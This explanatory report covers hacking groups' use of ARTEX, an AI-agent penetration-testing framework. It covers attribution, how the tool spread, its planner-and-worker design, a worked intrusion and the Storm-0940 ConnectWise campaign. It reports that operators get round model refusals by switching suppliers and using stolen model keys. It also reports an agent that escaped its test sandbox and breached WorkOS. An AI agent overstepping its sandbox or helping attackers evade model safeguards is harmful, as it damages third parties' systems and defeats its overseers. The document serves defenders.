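# Chinese and North Korean state hackers' use of the ARTEX AI framework, as reported by Microsoft in November 2026

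## What did Microsoft report in November 2026?

On 25 November 2026, Microsoft reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese and North Korean states had added ARTEX to their tools. ARTEX is an open-source framework, first published in July 2026, in which AI agents plan and carry out penetration tests with little human help. A penetration test is an attempt to find a computer system's weaknesses by breaking into it with the owner's permission, but ARTEX runs the same way without that permission.

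A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that reads and writes text and code, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps to reach a goal. Shivam notes in *ARTEX explained* that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside models. It is a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a division of tasks. When hackers use ARTEX to break into a bank, they choose the bank, another company's language model chooses the steps, and ARTEX passes those steps to ordinary hacking tools and tracks the results.

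### The six groups and their names

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), a technical post by the company's hacker-tracking team, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, names six groups: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft wrote that it had observed "both state-sponsored and financially motivated threat actors such as" these six "integrating ARTEX into their tooling", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The phrase "such as" means the list may not be complete. CrowdStrike, an American security company, has separately named a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda as an ARTEX user, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

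Microsoft's sentence also lists spies and criminals together without separating them, though the groups' names help tell them apart. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft confirms China link to SharePoint hacks* describes Microsoft's scheme for naming hacking groups after weather. Typhoon stands for China, Sleet for North Korea, Blizzard for Russia and Sandstorm for Iran, while Tempest marks gangs that work for money. Storm followed by a number is a provisional label for a group that Microsoft is still identifying. Once Microsoft has identified the group, it assigns a full name. For example, the North Korean group now called Coral Sleet was once Storm-1877.

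Four of the six therefore have names that indicate their country. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Salt Typhoon is the best known because the White House confirmed in December 2024 that it had broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies.

A Storm number, by contrast, doesn't indicate a group's country or motive, so the two Storm groups must be checked separately. In a 21 October post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft describes Storm-0940 as "China-state aligned" and active since 2021. "Aligned" is looser than "sponsored" and leaves open whether the Chinese state pays or directs the group.

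Storm-3358 is a criminal group. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), posted on 6 November, calls it financially motivated and mentions no state in its summary of the campaign. Citing the same post, the Vietnamese business site CafeF adds in *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng* that the group operates from Cambodia and mainly targets financial institutions in South-East Asia. Some coverage nonetheless links it to the Chinese state, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, which lists it among the "Chinese-nexus actors". The correct count is three groups linked to the Chinese state, two linked to North Korea, and one financially motivated group.

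### How Microsoft comes to see an attack

Microsoft can watch hackers at work because it runs many of the systems they want to enter. Each organisation that uses Microsoft 365, the company's cloud service for email and documents, has a separate space there, called a tenant, and Microsoft logs the sign-ins. The company confirmed Storm-0940's activity from system logs and other records, as the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Nhóm tin tặc dùng công cụ AI tấn công mạng*. Its security products also provide information about attacks, and Microsoft (2026) says that every attack it disrupts yields signals that help it detect later ones.

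In password spraying, an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. Storm-0940 did this to 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, all of them logged, with a peak of 2,900 in one minute. According to CafeF, Microsoft recorded no successful sign-ins.

Microsoft warned that no single company's data shows all of the activity because ARTEX works with almost any language model, the Argentine outlet Infobae reported in *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). These include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and models that someone has altered to remove their safeguards. A company that sells access to a model can see what an agent asks of that model, and Microsoft can see activity that reaches its customers.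 If a hacker runs a downloaded model against a firm that uses no Microsoft products, both may miss the attack.

To put a group on the list, Microsoft also has to make two separate judgments. The first is that ARTEX produced the traffic. On its default settings, the software doesn't disguise its traffic, and some of its requests carry recognisable labels. Attackers can change those labels, so Microsoft considers behaviour a better sign, namely a wide variety of requests in a short time and retries faster than any person could sustain.

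The other judgment is attribution, meaning who is behind the attack. Analysts compare the servers, habits and targets in a new case with those in old ones, and they usually say how confident they are in their conclusion. CrowdStrike, for example, judged "with moderate confidence" that the attacker behind a campaign against South Korean financial institutions was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Microsoft's sentence about the six groups includes no level of confidence. China rejects the attribution of Storm-0940's attacks. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "smears and attacks against China", as Singh (2026) reported in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*.

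### What Microsoft documents and what it only asserts

Most of the post of 25 November concerns the software. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, summarises it part by part: how ARTEX divides work among its agents, which tools it calls on, and what defenders can do. Microsoft lists eight kinds of behaviour that it had observed by November:

- scanning networks
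- mapping web applications
- attacking those applications
- attacking passwords
- planting a way back in
- reading the passwords and keys stored on a captured machine
- moving from that machine to others
- misusing identities in the cloud

Microsoft's description of ARTEX's design is the most reliable part of the report, because copies of the code are still in circulation and other researchers can check the description against them.

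Microsoft also describes some campaigns in detail, especially Storm-0940's. That group obtained application credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other firms' computers. An application credential is a secret that a program uses to sign in to a cloud service, such as a backup program that copies a firm's email every night. The group used these credentials to try to enter more than 2,250 tenants. In several of its attacks, it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Privileged access is administrator-level control, which includes the power to change other accounts and settings. Microsoft cautioned that most of the attempts failed and that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

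Microsoft described Storm-3358's methods but, as CafeF points out, did not give the number of victims, report any losses or name any countries. In another case, an agent searched GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for secrets that developers had left there by mistake. Five minutes later it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft cloud service for storing keys and passwords. Neither Help Net Security nor @IT connects that case with a named group.

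The other four groups are Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft had not linked any of them to ARTEX before, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026), a catalogue of AI incidents. The detailed accounts of the November post give no victim, date or method for any of the four. The closest to an exception is Jonathan Greig's report for The Record, *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026), which says the two Typhoon groups use the software for "network reconnaissance, credential attacks, and web application exploitation". But Microsoft's own summary uses those words for all six groups together, so they don't show which group did what.

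Microsoft's claims deserve weight because it has followed some of these groups for years and has an unusually wide view of attacks, but outsiders cannot test them. "Integrating ARTEX into their tooling" could mean that the hackers used it to break into a telephone company or that they tried it on their own servers. The headline-making claim that Salt Typhoon uses ARTEX has the least published evidence of any in the report.

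### Faster attacks with familiar techniques

Microsoft makes two main claims about what ARTEX does for an attacker. It brings speed and scale, and it brings no new techniques.

Microsoft wrote that ARTEX can go from a first look at a target to lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes", depending on how the operator has set it up and how well the target defends itself. @IT reports this condition, but several other outlets omit it. The published timings fit Microsoft's wording loosely. The GitHub case took five minutes, but it ended in data theft, and accounts of it do not mention lasting control. Storm-0940's fastest published route to privileged access took somewhat under three hours.

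The most quoted figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, comes from the October password spraying, which did not get the group into any account. Help Net Security describes the spraying together with other attacks that quickly succeeded, which makes it seem that the spraying led to privileged access within three hours.

The scale of the attacks is the better documented half of the claim. Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations within weeks. According to Infobae, once ARTEX has broken into one system, it immediately assigns more agents to the next stage, whereas a human team would have to find someone free to do it.

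The second claim limits the first, because ARTEX uses tools and methods that penetration testers and criminals already had, such as guessing weak passwords, exploiting flaws in websites and reading keys left in configuration files. Microsoft made the same point about the GitHub searches in a statement reported by Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. It said that searching public code for secrets is a well-documented practice, and that agents let attackers do more of it, faster, and act immediately on what they find.

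Even so, Microsoft's reporting changed a lot between March and November 2026. In March, Microsoft wrote that most malicious use of AI centred on producing text, code or media, such as deceptive emails. By November, it was describing agents that carry out most stages of an intrusion.

### Timeline

Some retellings give incorrect dates. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*, for example, dates ARTEX's appearance to the summer of 2025, a year too early.

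- **26 July 2026:** A developer who goes by Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub.
- **August:** Attackers are using it by this month at the latest, according to the FBI.
- **7 October:** CrowdStrike reports its use against South Korean financial institutions.
- **8 October:** Autumn-27 withdraws the code, but other people's copies remain.
- **21 October:** Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940.
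- **6 November:** Microsoft reports Storm-3358's campaign against the financial sector.
- **13 November:** The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX, which The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes at length.
- **24 November:** The New York Times and Nextgov report its alleged use against the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies.
- **25 November:** Microsoft publishes its analysis of ARTEX and the list of six groups.
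- **5 December:** The FBI warns of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, under way since at least October, Newsweek reports.

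## Where did ARTEX come from, and why did it keep spreading after its author withdrew it?

ARTEX's developer, a Chinese programmer who goes by Autumn-27 on GitHub, had earlier built ScopeSentry, a platform that lists an organisation's internet-facing websites, servers and other systems and checks them for weaknesses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that Censys, an American company that maps the machines on the internet, calls ScopeSentry a widely used Chinese platform.

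A scanner of this kind produces a list of assets. For a bank, the list might include an old supplier website still running on a forgotten server, but a person has to decide whether and how to test it. With ARTEX, AI agents make that decision, starting from the domains, internet addresses and other assets that ScopeSentry has found. Censys therefore describes ARTEX as an "AI agent layer" on top of the older program.

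Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and wrote that it was for authorised security testing, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The FBI and TechRadar's article on the Censys findings both date the release to July 2026, so the 2025 date in TechRadar's later article is a mistake.

Attackers adopted ARTEX quickly. The hacker who later attacked South Korean financial institutions had left folders open to the internet by mid-August, about three weeks after the release. CrowdStrike later found ARTEX settings and records of the hacker's instructions to AI models in such folders. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's threat researchers saw several groups using ARTEX from late August, including extortion gangs.

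### The withdrawal and the paid version

CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean attacks on 7 October. The next day, Autumn-27 denied any involvement, repeated that the tool was only for systems its user had permission to test, and took down the project's GitHub page. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the closing statement, in which Autumn-27 gave misuse as the reason and announced that the project "will no longer be updated and will be converted to closed source". There would be no new public versions or support for existing users.

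When a developer closes a program's source, they stop publishing the code for future versions. This has no effect on code that other people already have.

In November, a Beijing company called ThreatBook, which sells information about hackers and their methods, claimed ownership of ARTEX. According to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), the company says the software began as a personal project by one of its engineers, and The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. How a personal project became the company's property is unclear.

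ThreatBook now sells a version called ARTEX Pro. The company says that it vets the businesses that buy it, that the product blocks unauthorised access and high-risk attacks, and that it keeps none of its customers' business data (Fu, 2026, *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse*). Help Net Security notes that Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

A paid edition is consistent with the October statement, which ruled out new public versions but not private ones. However, the paid edition's safeguards cover only ThreatBook's own customers, and a criminal who already has a free copy from the summer has no reason to apply for a vetted one.

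Some coverage doesn't clearly distinguish the company's product from the copies. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists ARTEX Pro among the "community forks", along with versions that other people made from the public code.

### How copies outlived the original

GitHub users can copy a public project with one click. This creates a fork, a full copy under their own account that they can change or rename. People can also download the code to their own computers, and archives save snapshots of public projects in case the originals disappear. All of these copies remain if the author deletes the original, and the author can't delete them.

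Each user runs ARTEX on their own server, and it does not depend on servers run by its maker, so the takedown did not affect copies that were already running.

Datadog, an American company that sells tools for monitoring software, found that ARTEX had passed 12,000 forks, or copies, before the takedown, according to Freedom Bunker. That is about 160 a day over the 74 days the project was public. The figure doesn't measure how many people used ARTEX, let alone how many were attackers. Programmers often fork a project to read later and never run it, and the count leaves out people who downloaded the code directly.

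It is also unclear how many of the 12,000 forks are still online. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, mentions only "dozens" of copies on code-sharing platforms. A few are enough to keep ARTEX in use, but someone has to maintain them, because abandoned software gradually stops working as the tools and services it relies on change. The FBI found that people were still uploading and updating forks after the original had gone, so attackers did not have to rely on an ageing version.

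Some of these people have also changed the software. ScopeWeaver adapts ARTEX, which was released with a Chinese interface, for users in another language or region. AntiFox is a clone that attackers used to steal login details and get into accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to TechRadar. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Infrawatch, a cybersecurity company, counted more than 130 variants in an analysis published on 24 November. That number is much smaller than Datadog's because most forks are plain copies, not modified versions.

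YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one unofficial copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor. Other coverage does not confirm this. If it is true, hackers and lawful testers who installed that copy may have given whoever planted the backdoor hidden access to their own systems.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, said on 13 November that requests for AI hacking tools had risen more than tenfold since Autumn-27 removed the project, Fu reports. Cloudflare estimates that ARTEX and its copies make up 60 percent of the AI hacking tools available online. The withdrawal may not have caused the rise, because ARTEX was in the news for the whole period. Autumn-27 removed the project a day after CrowdStrike's report, and Microsoft's account of the ConnectWise attack followed two weeks later.

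Some of the demand for ARTEX is lawful. In early November, WorkOS, a company that provides sign-in software to other developers, confirmed that an AI agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications. A security researcher had been using ARTEX to measure how well AI models can hack, and the agent escaped its isolated test environment. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had taken. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS then began running ARTEX against its own systems to find other weaknesses. The original project had been closed for a month by then.

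### What the server counts measure

Forks show how widely people have copied the code, but not how many run it. To estimate that, researchers scan the internet for ARTEX's console, the web page where an operator sets goals and watches the agents work. A scanner can find the console if the operator has left it open to the public internet.

On 5 November, Censys reported finding 1,465 machines with an exposed console. Check Point, an Israeli security company, published its own count the same day. It found 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it before, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). The FBI's alert of 13 November cites "over 1,600" exposed consoles without naming the researchers, and Shivam traces that figure to Check Point.

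The two companies published on the same day, so the gap between 1,465 and 1,608 more likely comes from differences in how and when they scanned than from growth. Infrawatch offers better evidence of a trend because it tracked the number of ARTEX servers over time and saw a sharp rise in early November, about a month after the withdrawal.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 650 of the 1,465 machines Censys counted sit in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which suggests that one operator or hosting company set up each block. Without those blocks, about 815 installations look distinct from one another. This is probably the source of TechCrunch's figure of "more than 800".

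An exposed console also does not prove that its owner is a criminal. TechRadar calls the machines "malicious instances", but Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who wrote the report, told TechCrunch that some may belong to authorised testers. Censys looked for other signs of bad intent and found that 155 of the machines, about one in ten, also ran at least one other program that it classes as a threat. But that class includes ScopeSentry, so a lawful tester who runs Autumn-27's two programs together would be among the 155. The 32 machines with publicly readable folders of attack tools, some designed for use after a break-in, are stronger evidence of bad intent.

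The scans miss installations behind a firewall or on a private network, so both Censys and the FBI expect the true number to be higher. The hidden installations are also likely to differ from the visible ones. An operator who leaves a console open is either careless or has nothing to hide, which is unlikely to describe a well-trained state group. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many such groups use ARTEX.

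Censys also found CyberStrikeAI, another framework for AI-run penetration tests, on 70 of the machines where it found ARTEX, and Cutler concluded that operators seem to use several such frameworks side by side. India's national cyber response team warned on 4 November that a group it calls Crafty Falcon was attacking financial and cryptocurrency firms with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and a third framework, PentAGI. These operators would still have other frameworks to use if ARTEX became unavailable.

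### The comparison with Cobalt Strike

Security writers often compare ARTEX with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates a real attacker so that companies can test their defences. Criminals and spies adopted Cobalt Strike too, and it became common in real break-ins. Help Net Security says ARTEX is following the same path, "only much faster". Both programs were made for legitimate use and quickly misused. Some operators run both, and Censys found Cobalt Strike among the other tools on ARTEX machines.

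Cobalt Strike's makers, however, have always sold it under licence, so they can screen buyers, and criminals have mostly relied on stolen or cracked copies. ARTEX was free to everyone from its first day, and its owner began to vet customers only after thousands of people had the code. In this respect it is closer to Metasploit, a free, open-source testing tool that attackers have also used for many years.

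Cobalt Strike mainly helps a person control computers they have already broken into, and that person needs to know what to do next. ARTEX's agents choose the next step themselves, so people without the skill to make good use of a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike can still use ARTEX.

Unlike Cobalt Strike, which needs no outside service to choose its next move, ARTEX can do very little without a language model. This helps defenders, because a company that sells access to a model can refuse to serve an attacker even though nobody can recall ARTEX's code. An attacker can get round this by switching to a more permissive supplier or running an open-weight model on their own machines.

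## How does ARTEX carry out an attack?

ARTEX describes the situation to a language model, runs the action the model chooses, and saves the result. It repeats this cycle until the agents reach their goal or run out of time.

### The parts of the software

Autumn-27 built ARTEX from components that ordinary web businesses also use. The controlling program is written in Go, a general-purpose programming language. It starts the agents, exchanges text with the language models and runs the hacking tools. The operator works through a web console, which uses Next.js, a popular kit for building websites, according to @IT. PostgreSQL, a free database system and one of the most common in the world, stores what the agents find.

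ARTEX normally reaches the outside language models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. The model generally sees only the text of the current request, so ARTEX must include any background the model needs in each request. Black Engineer reports that Amazon observed this from 3 October to 5 November, when its decoys imitated the APIs of popular language models and agents sent them requests containing records from ARTEX campaigns.

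ARTEX comes with 13 basic hacking tools, @IT reports. They can scan networks, map web applications, attack through a web browser and upload web shells, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A web shell is a small program that an attacker plants on a website to send commands to its server. ARTEX mostly targets websites and APIs, but its agents can also run commands directly on a machine they have broken into.

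### How the agents divide the work

An attack starts with a target and an objective in plain language. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, a report on the FBI's alert, describes ARTEX as turning such objectives into machine commands. ARTEX does this in several steps and gives each one to a different model or agent.

A goals model splits the objective into smaller ones that ARTEX can check. For example, "Test the shop's security" has no clear end, so a smaller goal might be "Read one record from the shop's customer database", which is met only if the record comes back. Checking matters because language models sometimes report success when they have achieved nothing.

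A planner agent then reads what the other agents have found and issues short instructions called intents. An intent might be to list the programs running on one server. A worker agent carries out the intent with the hacking tools, reads their output and saves anything new.

Workers can also write their own tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google's threat researchers found that frameworks of this kind use language models to write single-use attack code, then change tactics based on what happens when it runs. A script that fails on one server can therefore be revised.

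Accounts differ on how many tasks ARTEX runs at once. Black Engineer describes a planner that keeps an ordered to-do list and hands out a task only after the earlier steps have succeeded. @IT describes agents working in parallel. Both can be true if only the tasks that depend on an earlier result have to wait. For example, two agents could examine two servers at the same time once both servers have been found.

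At the end, a reporter agent writes up each confirmed flaw, with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration that it can be exploited. A lawful tester can give this report to the client, but a criminal can use it to get back in.

Microsoft describes these four roles. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, which covers findings by Google and the FBI, reports six specialised agents. The higher figure may come from counting different kinds of worker separately or from a different version of the software.

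### The asset graph and the exploration graph

The agents share their findings through two graphs in the database. Each graph is a set of points joined by lines.

The asset graph records what the agents have found, such as domains, servers and services, and how these connect. It might show that a server belongs to a particular domain and runs a staff sign-in page. The exploration graph records what the agents have tried and learned, with every goal, step and flaw linked to the asset it concerns. For the same sign-in page, it might show that an agent tried common passwords and that the page locked the account.

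The names of the two graphs come from Black Engineer, which relies on an unnamed technology commentator. In @IT's summary of Microsoft's analysis, a single "knowledge graph" holds both the assets and the findings. Both accounts agree on what ARTEX records, so the difference matters little for understanding how the software works.

These records address a common weakness of AI agents. Most agents choose each action by rereading a growing history of what they have done. *Procedural Graphs* (Arık, 2026) reports that as this history gets longer, agents can lose track of their objectives, use tools in the wrong order and repeat actions that didn't work. Agents given a graph of which kinds of step should follow which did consistently better than agents that relied on other forms of memory. ARTEX's graphs hold findings, not procedures, so that result doesn't measure how well they work. But they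 address the same problem by keeping the goals and failed attempts in the database however long the attack lasts.

The database also means no single agent has to keep track of the whole attack. A worker needs only its intent and the facts relevant to it. If a worker stops halfway, another can continue from what it saved.

Black Engineer's one example of a long operation also comes from the unnamed commentator. At Barracuda, an American security company, an attack began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. The account doesn't include how often a person stepped in, so it is stronger evidence that these operations can last for days than that agents can run them alone.

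Each update to the graphs sets off another round of planning. A conventional scanner works through a fixed list of checks, whatever it finds along the way. In a break-in, however, one discovery can change which step is most useful next. If a worker finds a password, the planner can send another worker to use it immediately, without waiting for the rest of the scan. A failure is useful too, because it tells the planner which route to drop. The cycle continues until the agents achieve their objectives or reach the limits that the operator has set on time and activity, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *O que é Artex?*

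### A worked example

Suppose an online travel agency hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could read its customers' bookings. To make the test safe, the agency adds a fake booking to its database for the tester to look for. The tester limits ARTEX to the agency's own systems, and the goals model sets two objectives: get into a system that isn't meant to be public, and read the fake booking.

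In the first round, the asset graph contains only the agency's domain name. The planner issues a task to survey what the agency has online, and a worker finds the main website and a staff sign-in page.

That update starts the second round. The planner issues two intents, and two workers carry them out at the same time. One worker tests the sign-in page for weak passwords and fails because the page locks accounts after a few wrong guesses. The other reads the code that the main website sends to every visitor's browser and finds the address of an old portal where hotels once managed their reservations.

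By the third round, password guessing has failed and no worker has examined the portal, so the planner sends one there to look for files that shouldn't be public. The worker finds the password to the bookings database in an old settings file and tries it. The connection fails because the database accepts connections only from the agency's own servers.

After this second failure, the planner makes control of the portal the goal of the fourth round, because the portal runs on one of the agency's own servers. A worker finds that the portal's form for uploading hotel photographs also accepts programs. The worker uses the form to take control of the server, connects to the database from there and reads the fake booking.

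| Round | Added to the asset graph | Added to the exploration graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main website, staff sign-in page | Survey completed |
| 2 | Old hotel portal | Password guessing failed: accounts lock. Website code read: portal found |
| 3 | Bookings database and its password | Flaw: public settings file. Outside connection to database failed |
| 4 | Portal server, now under the tester's control | Flaw: unsafe upload form. Both objectives met |

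With both objectives met, the planner stops and the reporter writes up the settings file and the upload form. The password guessing stays in the exploration graph but doesn't go into the list of flaws, because it didn't reveal one.

SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes a similar order in real attacks, with agents first checking a website for exposed files, flaws and internal API addresses, then moving on to sign-in pages and password resets. Forgotten systems like the hotel portal are also realistic targets. According to NDTV Profit, the FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that their owners overlook, including portals for partners and suppliers.

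Real attacks are less tidy than the example. In one case Google investigated, an attacker used valid login details to enter a company's Linux business system, then tried to take control of the server through its database. The attempt produced 240 log entries. Some recorded errors that suggest several agents were pursuing the same goal and overwriting each other's work, @IT reports. Sharing records evidently doesn't guarantee that agents coordinate well. After the errors, ARTEX rewrote its scripts and web shells and tried to run them in a different way.

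The agents do not always find another route when an attempt fails. Google saw some fail because the account they had captured lacked the necessary cloud permissions. In other cases, security software on the victim's machines stopped them from spreading.

### The eight areas of behaviour

@IT gives examples for most of the eight kinds of behaviour on Microsoft's list:

- Network reconnaissance: agents find out which machines they can reach and what those machines run.
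- Web application reconnaissance: agents read the code that a website sends to browsers, looking for pages and APIs that visitors don't normally see.
- Web application attacks: agents test for common mistakes, such as an upload form that accepts programs or a page that shows one customer's records to another.
- Credential attacks: agents try to get into accounts by guessing passwords, including by password spraying.
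- Persistence: agents plant a web shell so that the attacker can return later.
- Credential access: agents collect passwords and keys from a machine they have entered, or copy whole databases.
- Lateral movement: agents use a captured machine to reach others on the same network.
- Abuse of cloud identities: agents examine what a captured account is allowed to do, then add new credentials or give themselves a more powerful role.

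The list roughly follows the order of a break-in, but an attack doesn't need to include every item. An attacker who starts with a stolen cloud key can skip to the last item. In the cloud, adding a credential also serves as persistence, because it gives the attacker another way to sign in if the owner cancels the stolen key. Infobae describes agents doing this to keep their access.

ARTEX's abilities depend partly on which tools its operator has added. Attackers can add tools for credential attacks, for example, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's list describes what it has seen attackers do with the software, so a fresh copy may not be able to do all of it.

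### Switching between models

ARTEX makes many requests to language models, because each plan and each reading of a tool's output takes at least one. Companies that sell access to models limit each customer's use with quotas, which cap total use over a period such as a month, and rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a short time. Several agents working in parallel can quickly reach either limit.

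The operator can give ARTEX a prioritized list of models and access keys, the secrets that identify a customer to a model supplier. When a supplier's quota runs out or its rate limit blocks further requests, ARTEX automatically switches to the next supplier or key, @IT reports. It waits a set time before using the blocked one again.

An operator might put a strong commercial model first, a cheaper one second, and an open-weight model on their own server third. If the first reaches its limit while the operator is asleep, the next request goes to the second and the attack continues. The second model can take over because it receives the same goals and findings from ARTEX's database, though a weaker model may make poorer use of them.

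Some attackers add other people's keys to the pool. Black Engineer reports that in the most significant ARTEX campaign Amazon observed, the agents stole credentials for AI models, and the attackers used them to pay for the search for more credentials.

A model may also refuse a request because it looks like a crime, even when quota remains. @IT describes automatic switching only for quotas and rate limits, so getting around refusals appears to depend on which models the operator chooses. The FBI found that attackers use Chinese models most.

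Switching also divides the evidence of an attack, because each supplier sees only the requests that it answered.

### What the human operator still does

The operator chooses the target and sets the scope, which is the list of systems the agents may touch. Lawful testers use the scope to keep the agents away from systems the client doesn't own. Attackers don't have to do this, but a narrow scope still saves them time and money. The operator also chooses the models, adds any extra tools and sets the limits at which ARTEX must stop.

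According to Shivam, the console shows the agents' activity, their findings and the network traffic during an attack, and the operator can intervene when necessary. The most important decisions probably come when the agents gain access to something valuable, and someone may have to decide whether to copy the data and leave, go further into the network, or wait. The operator can also abandon a route that is wasting time.

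The FBI describes this human input as minimal. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google said on 16 November that it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months. The forecast implies that people still direct at least parts of the more sophisticated attacks.

### No disguise by default

By default, ARTEX does not disguise its traffic or the commands it runs on a captured machine. This is probably because its stated purpose is authorised testing, where hiding is often unnecessary because the client already knows that the tester is there.

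The agents' speed also makes them easy to notice. In one case, agents examining permissions in an Amazon cloud account carried out 27 operations in 23 seconds, @IT reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that such attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security.

When a security system blocks ARTEX's agents, they can change their IP address and try again, SlashGear reports. This hides where the requests come from, but not how many there are or how fast they arrive. To hide those, an operator would have to slow the agents down and let them try fewer things, giving up some of the speed that makes ARTEX useful.

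## How did Storm-0940 use ARTEX against ConnectWise's customers?

In October 2026, Storm-0940 tried to get into other organisations' Microsoft 365 tenants in two ways. It guessed passwords for 327 accounts, without success. It also signed in with application credentials stolen from ConnectWise, which gave it access to more than 300 tenants without any user's password. Microsoft described both operations in its post of 21 October. Many retellings merge the two and wrongly attribute the high speed of the failed attack to the successful one.

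### Storm-0940 before ARTEX

Storm-0940 aims mainly to steal data, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It usually gets in by password spraying or by exploiting flaws in internet-facing systems. It then keeps its access by adding its own credentials to applications the victim already trusts.

In October 2024, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 was using passwords guessed through Quad7, a network of thousands of hijacked routers, mostly in homes and small offices. Quad7 usually tried each account only once a day and spread its attempts over many IP addresses, so a failed sign-in looked like an employee's typing mistake.

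The 2026 campaign, which began in September, was much noisier and targeted hundreds of organisations in 14 sectors, including defence, semiconductors, government, law and think tanks. Microsoft knows of no other name for the group in the security industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, so outsiders have little independent research on it to compare with Microsoft's.

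### The password spray of 10–14 October

More than 111,000 of the more than 151,000 failed sign-ins over the five days came on 11 October, when the rate peaked at 2,900 a minute. At that rate, 111,000 attempts would take about 38 minutes, so the peak can have lasted only a small part of the day.

Accounts lock after too many wrong passwords. Each account received about 460 attempts on average, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures apiece. As a result, almost 98 percent of the attempts hit a locked account, Tom's Hardware reports. These attempts could not succeed, because a locked account rejects even the correct password. If that share holds for all five days, only about 3,000 attempts tested a password, or roughly nine per account.

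The spray produced no access tokens (the temporary passes that Microsoft's systems issue after a sign-in) and changed no organisation's accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

Huntress, a company that watches for break-ins at small and medium-sized businesses, saw what may be part of the same operation. On 13 and 14 October, someone using one internet address tried and failed to guess passwords at four law firms. The next day, someone using the same address began signing in to tenants as ConnectWise's backup application.

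### Why one stolen credential opens many tenants

ConnectWise sells most of its products to managed service providers (MSPs), outside firms that run the computers of small and medium-sized companies. One of these products is Cloud Backup, which ConnectWise acquired when it bought the product's maker, SkyKick, in 2024. Cloud Backup copies a client's email, files and Teams chats so that the client can restore them after an accidental deletion or a ransomware attack, as Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains.

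To make copies when nobody is at work, the program needs standing access to each client's tenant. Suppose an accountancy firm with 40 employees hires an MSP, which sets up Cloud Backup for it. The access works like this:

1. An administrator approves the application once. Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins, adds an entry for the application to the firm's tenant and attaches the approved permissions.
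2. ConnectWise keeps the application's credential. It uses the same credential for the accountancy firm as for its other Cloud Backup customers.
3. When a backup is due, the program sends Microsoft the credential and the name of the firm's tenant. Microsoft checks that the credential is right and that the tenant has an entry for the application.
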